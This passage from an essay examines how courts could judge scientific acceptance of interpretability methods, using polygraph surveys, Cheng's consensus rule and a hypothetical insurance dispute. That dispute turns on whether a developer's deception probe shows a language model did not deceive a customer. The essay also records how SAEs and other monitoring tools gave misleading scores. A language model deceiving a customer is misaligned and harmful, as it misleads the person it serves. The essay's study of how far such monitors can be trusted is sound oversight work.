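|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps that ignore the weights | 2014 | 2018 | About 4 years | Both |
| Neuron labels that change with the dataset | 2014 for images, 2019 for language | 2021 | 7 or 2 years | Insiders |
| DAS using dormant pathways | March 2023 | November 2023 | 8 months | Insiders |
| DAS exaggerating effects | March 2023 | November 2026 | 3 years 8 months | Researchers outside the team that created DAS |
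| Good SAE scores on random networks | September 2023 | January 2025 | 16 months | Insiders |
| Good SAE scores with near-random directions | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months | Insiders |

Most of the people who found these problems were specialists, and several had a stake in the methods they criticized. Three of the four researchers on Heap and colleagues' paper had developed new kinds of SAE, as had Korznikov and colleagues. The BERT study came from Google, but most of the people who found the problems with DAS and SAEs didn't work for a leading AI developer. A judge who treated such developers' interpretability teams as the whole specialist community would have missed much of the criticism.

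### A field that corrects itself, or one that accepts too early

The table can support a favourable view of specialists. They looked for faults in their own tools, published the faults they found and usually suggested a control that others could use. In two cases they did so within a year and a half. Geiger co-wrote the critics' paper about a method he had helped to develop.

The record can also support a less favourable view. Before Heap and colleagues published their control, researchers had applied SAEs to some of the most capable models of the time. None of these controls needed a scientific breakthrough, and several would have been possible from the start.

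The field has also been slow to apply the lessons of one method to the next. Researchers were already testing probes on randomized representations in 2018, the year of the saliency-map tests, but they did not run similar tests on SAEs for large models until 2025. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) describes two more explanation methods that seemed sound until researchers added controls. One of them, property inference, scored well even on random or corrupted features.

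Both views are partly right. A few people can expose an error, but a method becomes accepted when many people use it, and most of them never test it as carefully. Based on this record, a judge has good reason to trust specialists' criticism but less reason to trust their early enthusiasm. A method's popularity among specialists should count for little until somebody has tried the obvious controls on a realistic case.

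Specialists were often too quick to accept a way of measuring success, rather than the method itself. The 2025 and 2026 studies don't rule out that SAEs are useful, but they show that a good interpretability score isn't enough to prove it. If the developer's expert testified that the "deception" latent scored 0.9, the judge could ask what a latent from a random network would score. The judge wouldn't have to be an amateur scientist to ask that, and an expert who couldn't answer would have a weak case for reliability.

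The table can include only errors that somebody found, so it can't show what share of errors specialists catch. The average delay would also be longer if the table included illusions that nobody has noticed yet. Insiders may dominate the list just because few outsiders have looked.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

An experiment could compare specialists with other machine learning researchers. Both groups would see 40 interpretability results, 20 from trained models and 20 from random ones, and try to tell which are which. They could request further tests, but would not be told which model produced each result. Someone guessing would get about 20 right. If specialists averaged 35 and the other researchers 25, working closely with the methods would seem to help. If both groups averaged about 22, specialists' acceptance would deserve no extra weight on this kind of question.

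An audit could estimate how many errors the field misses. An independent team would choose 100 published findings at random and repeat each one with suitable controls. Suppose 30 failed. The field would be correcting itself well if specialists had already publicly questioned 25 of those, but accepting too many findings too early if they had questioned only five.

The audit team would have to agree on the controls with both the original researchers and their critics before running them. Otherwise, many of the 30 failures could be disputed, as with DAS, where the two sides disagree about whether the control itself is any good.

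## How acceptance could be measured

A judge who has settled on a community and a use still needs evidence of what that community thinks. The judge can hear experts testify about their colleagues' views, read the literature, look for statements by scientific societies, or rely on a vote or a survey. These sources can produce very different results for the same method. The best-documented example is the polygraph, a descendant of the lie detector in *Frye*.

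### Testimony, publications, statements and votes

Testimony is the easiest evidence to get, but each side picks its own witness. *Adversarial Economics in Antitrust Litigation* (Haw, 2012) argued that this tends to obscure agreement among academics, because in court small differences can look important and settled questions can look deadlocked. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists doubt that a low probe score shows honesty. The developer in the flood case only has to find one of the other five, and the jury then sees one expert on each side.

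The literature covers more people, but counting papers measures interest in a method, not how many researchers accept it. In *The Consensus Rule*, the law professor Cheng (2022) discusses an alternative, which is to study who cites whom. If papers fall into two camps that mostly cite their own side, researchers are probably divided. If the camps merge over time, the researchers may have come to agree.

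The usual measure, called modularity, compares the share of citations that stay within a camp with the share expected by chance. Suppose two equally active camps make 100 citations in total, 90 of them to their own side. Chance would give 50, so the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only 60 citations stayed within the camps, it would be 0.1. Modularity would probably work badly for interpretability. The two sides in the dispute over distributed alignment search cited each other and still disagreed, and much of the argument about SAEs took place in blog posts and comments.

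A statement by a society or expert committee is better evidence of acceptance if its drafters studied the research and held different views. Many societies supported the medical consensus statement in *Nieves*, but it could not show what engineers accepted. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, a review by OTA, which advised the US Congress on technology, had a more varied advisory panel. The panel included the president of the polygraph firm John E. Reid & Associates and David Lykken, one of the polygraph's best-known critics. But OTA took sole responsibility for the text, so a court could not treat it as a statement the two men had agreed on.

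The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) separated basic science about what the polygraph measures from studies of how accurate it is in particular settings. A judge assessing a deception probe should also separate these two kinds of evidence, because an expert can doubt the theory behind an instrument and still accept its measured error rate.

A vote, such as the acoustics society's 42–0 vote against voiceprints, gives a clear count, but only of the members who took part and only on the exact question they answered. A survey has the same limits, although a careful one can reach people who would never attend a meeting or testify for either side.

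### What the polygraph surveys found

According to Ben-Shakhar's *A Critical Review of the Control Questions Test (CQT)*, the control question test is the most widely used polygraph test. An examiner compares a person's physical reactions to questions about a crime with their reactions to uncomfortable questions about other things, such as whether they have ever lied to get out of trouble. Stronger reactions to the crime questions count as a sign of lying.

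In 1982, Gallup interviewed 155 members of the Society for Psychophysiological Research, who study how mental states affect bodily responses such as sweating and heart rate. Gallup asked them which of four descriptions best fit polygraph results: reliable enough to use alone, useful alongside other information, of questionable usefulness, or useless. About 60% chose "useful alongside other information".

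Roughly a decade later, Susan Amato and Charles Honts asked members of the same society the same question and got almost the same result, but only about 30% of those they contacted replied. More than 80% of respondents who called themselves highly informed considered the polygraph useful.

Iacono and Lykken (1997), in *The Validity of the Lie Detector*, surveyed members of this society (91% responded) and Fellows of the American Psychological Association's general psychology division (74% responded). This time, only 36% of the psychophysiologists and 30% of the psychologists said the control question test rested on sound psychological principles. No more than about a quarter of each group thought courts should admit a failed test.

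The same people were much more favourable to the guilty knowledge test, which uses the same equipment but checks whether a suspect reacts more strongly to details that only the culprit should know. Among the psychophysiologists, 77% considered it sound, as did 72% of the psychologists. The result depended much more on which test the question named (about 40 points) than on the respondents' field (five or six points). If Iacono and Lykken had asked whether "polygraph testing" was sound, nobody could have known which test the answers were about.

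The wording also helps explain why the earlier surveys looked more favorable to the polygraph, since a test can be useful alongside other information without being accurate enough for a trial. But when Iacono and Lykken repeated the Gallup question, fewer than half of the psychophysiologists chose "useful", which suggests that opinions had also changed or that the samples differed.

A low response rate to a survey makes it hard to tell how much of a community accepts a method. Suppose a society has 100 members, 30 reply, and 21 of those accept the method. Acceptance among respondents is 70%, but acceptance among all members could be anywhere from 21% to 91%, depending on what the other 70 think. If 90 reply and 63 accept it, acceptance among respondents is still 70%, but acceptance among all members must be between 63% and 73%.

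The people running the surveys also had a stake in the results. Honts was a polygraph researcher and examiner, and Lykken had invented the guilty knowledge test. Each survey's results supported its authors' side. Either result could still be right, but a court would have more reason to trust a survey that both sides had designed together.

People still used the polygraph. Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector* describes how police embraced it while scientists scorned it. In 1998, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military trials, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that there was no consensus that such evidence was reliable.

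### Cheng's consensus rule

Cheng thinks courts should give expert opinion even more weight than *Frye* did. Under *Daubert*, judges assess scientific arguments and jurors choose between the experts whom judges allow to testify, although courts call experts because judges and jurors don't know the subject. Cheng would instead ask jurors whether the relevant scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than whether the drug causes it. If the community believes so, jurors would have to treat causation as established.

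Under *Frye*, the judge decides whether experts accept a method, and jurors who hear the testimony may still ignore it. Under Cheng's rule, the jurors decide what experts believe and must then follow it. When experts are divided, a *Frye* court excludes the evidence, but Cheng would let the jury decide, preferably by choosing between established schools of thought instead of inventing its own theory.

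Cheng defines consensus as a position that reasonable experts, including those who personally disagree with it, would recognize as the community's. It doesn't have to be unanimous, and Cheng doesn't want a numerical threshold, partly because the parties would try to manipulate it.

This rule is hard to apply to the flood case because experts have no collective view on whether one model misled one customer. Cheng suggests that jurors could ask what the community would probably have concluded, or identify a method the community accepts and defer to an expert who applies it. If the community believed that a probe score below 0.1 showed honesty, the jury would then have to accept this. If the community were divided, the jury would hear from both sides, so the developer would do better than in a *Frye* court.

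Under this rule, courts would be slow to respond to critics. Cheng admits that they would have ignored a pioneering 1989 critique in which professors of law and psychology challenged handwriting analysis. In interpretability, a few people have repeatedly exposed errors that most users of a method had missed, so waiting for a majority to agree could do harm. Cheng replies that judges cannot tell which early critics are right. This is a good reply when the criticism is technical, but a judge can easily understand the objection that nobody has tested a probe on insurance conversations.

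### Whether outsiders can recognize a consensus

Cheng thinks jurors can work out what experts believe, because doing so takes no scientific expertise. Robert Evans (2022), the sociologist who helped develop the idea of the core set, disagreed in an article also titled *The Consensus Rule*. He pointed out that agreement depends on how strong the claim is. More experts will accept that X and Y are correlated than that X causes Y. Different fields can also reach different conclusions, each widely supported within its own field. The parties would then argue about what experts believe and which experts matter, instead of about the science.

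Weinel (2023) argues in *The Adversity of Adversarialism* that Cheng's rule reproduces the problem it was meant to solve. Evans agrees that choosing between rival accounts of a field takes some knowledge of how that field works, which outsiders lack. For example, a juror would probably not know that colleagues had stopped taking an eminent professor's theory seriously years ago.

Evans and Harry Collins had earlier proposed a separate institution, which they called the Owls, to issue authoritative judgments on what scientists agree about. Evans concedes that courts handle too many cases, too quickly, for this to be practical. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, would instead give the task to the trial judge. At a pretrial hearing, witnesses would describe what their field believes, not what they personally think.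 Some witnesses could be social scientists who had studied the field. If the judge found a consensus, the jury would have to follow it. Otherwise, *Daubert* would apply as it does now.

Caudill and colleagues prefer judges because judges meet many experts and can get better at assessing them. They cite a study of 11 Helsinki verdicts on brain injuries, in which judges who could not assess the medicine relied on what the experts said about each other's claims and standing. But those judges repeatedly saw the same kind of dispute, and often the same experts. Caudill and colleagues acknowledge that American federal judges deal with experts from many fields. Few are likely to hear enough cases about deception probes to learn whom interpretability researchers respect.

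Judges may also find this harder than Caudill and colleagues expect, as one of their own examples suggests. In 2024, they described the dispute over shaken baby syndrome as a manufactured controversy that a judge looking for consensus would recognize. The following year, six of the seven justices in *Nieves* found that the diagnosis lacked general acceptance, because they counted biomechanical engineers as well as doctors. Caudill and colleagues also write that a consensus in one relevant field can be enough, unless it is biased or a fringe view, whereas New Jersey requires acceptance in every relevant field. A judge could not learn which of these rules to follow from experience with witnesses.

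Cheng's main answer is that identifying a consensus only has to be easier than deciding the science. Jurors already handle vague questions, such as whether somebody acted reasonably. In later work that Caudill and colleagues quote, Cheng and co-authors added that courts defer to experts about foreign languages. When translators disagree, judges assume there is a standard translation most bilingual people would accept, and nobody expects jurors to learn the language.

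This is a good defence of asking what experts believe, but Cheng offers less guidance on which experts to ask. Courts would decide that case by case, and Cheng expects valid outside criticism to eventually persuade more and more insiders, but a judge who has to rule this year can't wait for that. A survey would show how many people accept a precisely worded claim, so the judge would not have to guess from the testimony of two witnesses, but it would not settle whose answers count.

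### One set of answers, four rulings

Suppose a survey asks everyone in three groups whether a method is reliable enough for a particular use. All the figures are invented:

- Of 400 interpretability researchers, 280 accept it (70%). Among the 150 of them who have no stake in the method, 75 accept it (50%).
- Of 4,000 other machine learning researchers, 1,800 accept it (45%), 1,000 reject it and 1,200 don't know. Without the last group, acceptance is 64%.
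- Of 200 measurement specialists, 80 accept it (40%).

Courts don't usually set a percentage for general acceptance, but suppose this judge wants at least 60%.

| Whose acceptance counts | Acceptance | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 70% | Admit |
| The wider machine learning field | 45%, or 64% without "don't know" | Exclude, or admit |
| Every field the claim rests on | 40% in measurement | Exclude |
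| Experts with no stake | 50% of disinterested specialists | Exclude |

Adding the interpretability researchers to the wider field makes little difference. Acceptance becomes 47%, or 65% without the "don't know" answers.

The ruling on the wider field depends on how the "don't know" answers are counted. It seems better to leave them out, as long as enough informed people remain and the judge sees both percentages. The proponent's burden of proof is a reason to count them against the method, but the court in the Nalline case did not treat ignorance as rejection. Leaving them out could also lead to a finding of acceptance among measurement specialists. If 80 of the 120 specialists who did not accept the method had answered "don't know", acceptance among the rest would be 67%.

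The result for disinterested specialists is harder to interpret. If 75 of the 150 specialists without a stake accept the method, then 205 of the 250 with a stake do, or 82%. The gap could mean that a stake biases people, or that people who use the method every day have seen better evidence for it. A judge could learn more by looking at researchers who have tested the method but have nothing to gain from it. If they also split evenly, bias would be the more likely explanation.

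The rulings also depend on the threshold. If the judge required two-thirds, only the interpretability researchers' answers would get the method admitted. This supports Cheng's worry about fixed thresholds, since a lawyer could win by arguing about a few percentage points. But a judge who doesn't name a number still has to decide whether 64% is enough, and may find it harder to explain why.

### What exists for interpretability

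Neither the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues nor the 2022 survey of language researchers included a question about whether a particular method was accurate enough for a particular use, so their results don't answer a court's question.

The 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability is fairly close to a joint statement, but nobody chose its authors to represent the field. A court could use the review as evidence that specialists had serious doubts at the time, but it would be much weaker evidence that they accepted anything in particular.

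In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles for explainable AI, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The joint AI committee of the main international standards organizations has also worked on explainability. General principles like these don't set a maximum miss rate for a deception probe, so following them would not show that the developer's probe was accurate enough.

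A more specific standard could help courts. Cheng suggests that when forensic scientists add outside recommendations to their accreditation standards, work that meets those standards represents what the community accepts. A standard for deception probes could require developers to test a probe on the kind of conversation in dispute and report how often it misses deception at the threshold they use. The judge could then decide whether the developer had met the standard, which is easier than estimating what hundreds of researchers think.

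### A survey question for the flood case

A useful question would name the method, the use and the accuracy required. For the developer's probe, it might read:

> A developer trained a linear probe to detect deceptive answers by a language model. In a conversation about home insurance, the probe's score stayed below 0.1, and the developer wants to use this as evidence that the model was not deceiving the customer. Does the available evidence show that, in conversations like this, the probe scores below 0.1 on no more than 5% of deceptive answers and on at least 90% of honest ones?
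>
> - Yes
> - No, the evidence shows that it is less accurate than this
> - No, there is too little evidence to tell
> - I don't know the evidence well enough to answer

The last two options should be counted differently. Someone who has studied the evidence and found too little of it does not accept the method for this use, so that answer should count against the developer, while an answer from someone who has not studied it should not count either way. Respondents would also need the developer's test results and a definition of "deceptive" that matches what the judge plans to tell the jury about "knowingly", because otherwise they might be answering different questions.

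The accuracy figures are only examples. If the chance that the model was being deceptive started at 50%, a low score from a probe that just met this standard would reduce it to about 5% (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90)). Whether that is good enough depends on how bad it would be to get the case wrong, and Cheng is right that experts deserve no special deference on such value judgments. The judge should therefore choose the figures, and the experts should say whether the probe meets them.

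The survey could ask a random half of the respondents a more modest question, such as whether probes can detect information related to deception. If 80% said yes to that and 25% to the full question, the judge would know not to treat a witness's statement that "the field accepts probes" as support for the developer's claim.

The survey should also ask about each person's field, their experience of testing probes and any stake they have in the result, so that the judge can calculate acceptance under each of the four views. Cheng's definition of consensus suggests also asking respondents whether, regardless of their own opinion, it would be fair to say that their field accepts this use.

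Finding the right people to survey would be harder than it was for the polygraph, because interpretability has no society whose membership list covers the field. The organizers could start with everyone who had recently published a test of a probe, and draw the other groups at random from conference authors and measurement societies. Following up with 200 people until 180 replied would be better than emailing 2,000 and getting 300 replies.

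The developer's experts and the customer's experts should agree on the survey's wording and sample before anyone sees an answer, to avoid repeating the problems of the polygraph surveys. Cheng describes a similar idea, where opposing researchers write a joint statement.

This would be expensive for a dispute over one flooded ground floor. Cheng also mentions a cheaper procedure, proposed by the legal scholar Adina Schwartz, in which a third party finds two experts who don't work together and asks each whether the field accepts a method. They could answer the same question about the probe, but two people's answers couldn't reliably show whether acceptance was 50% or 70%.
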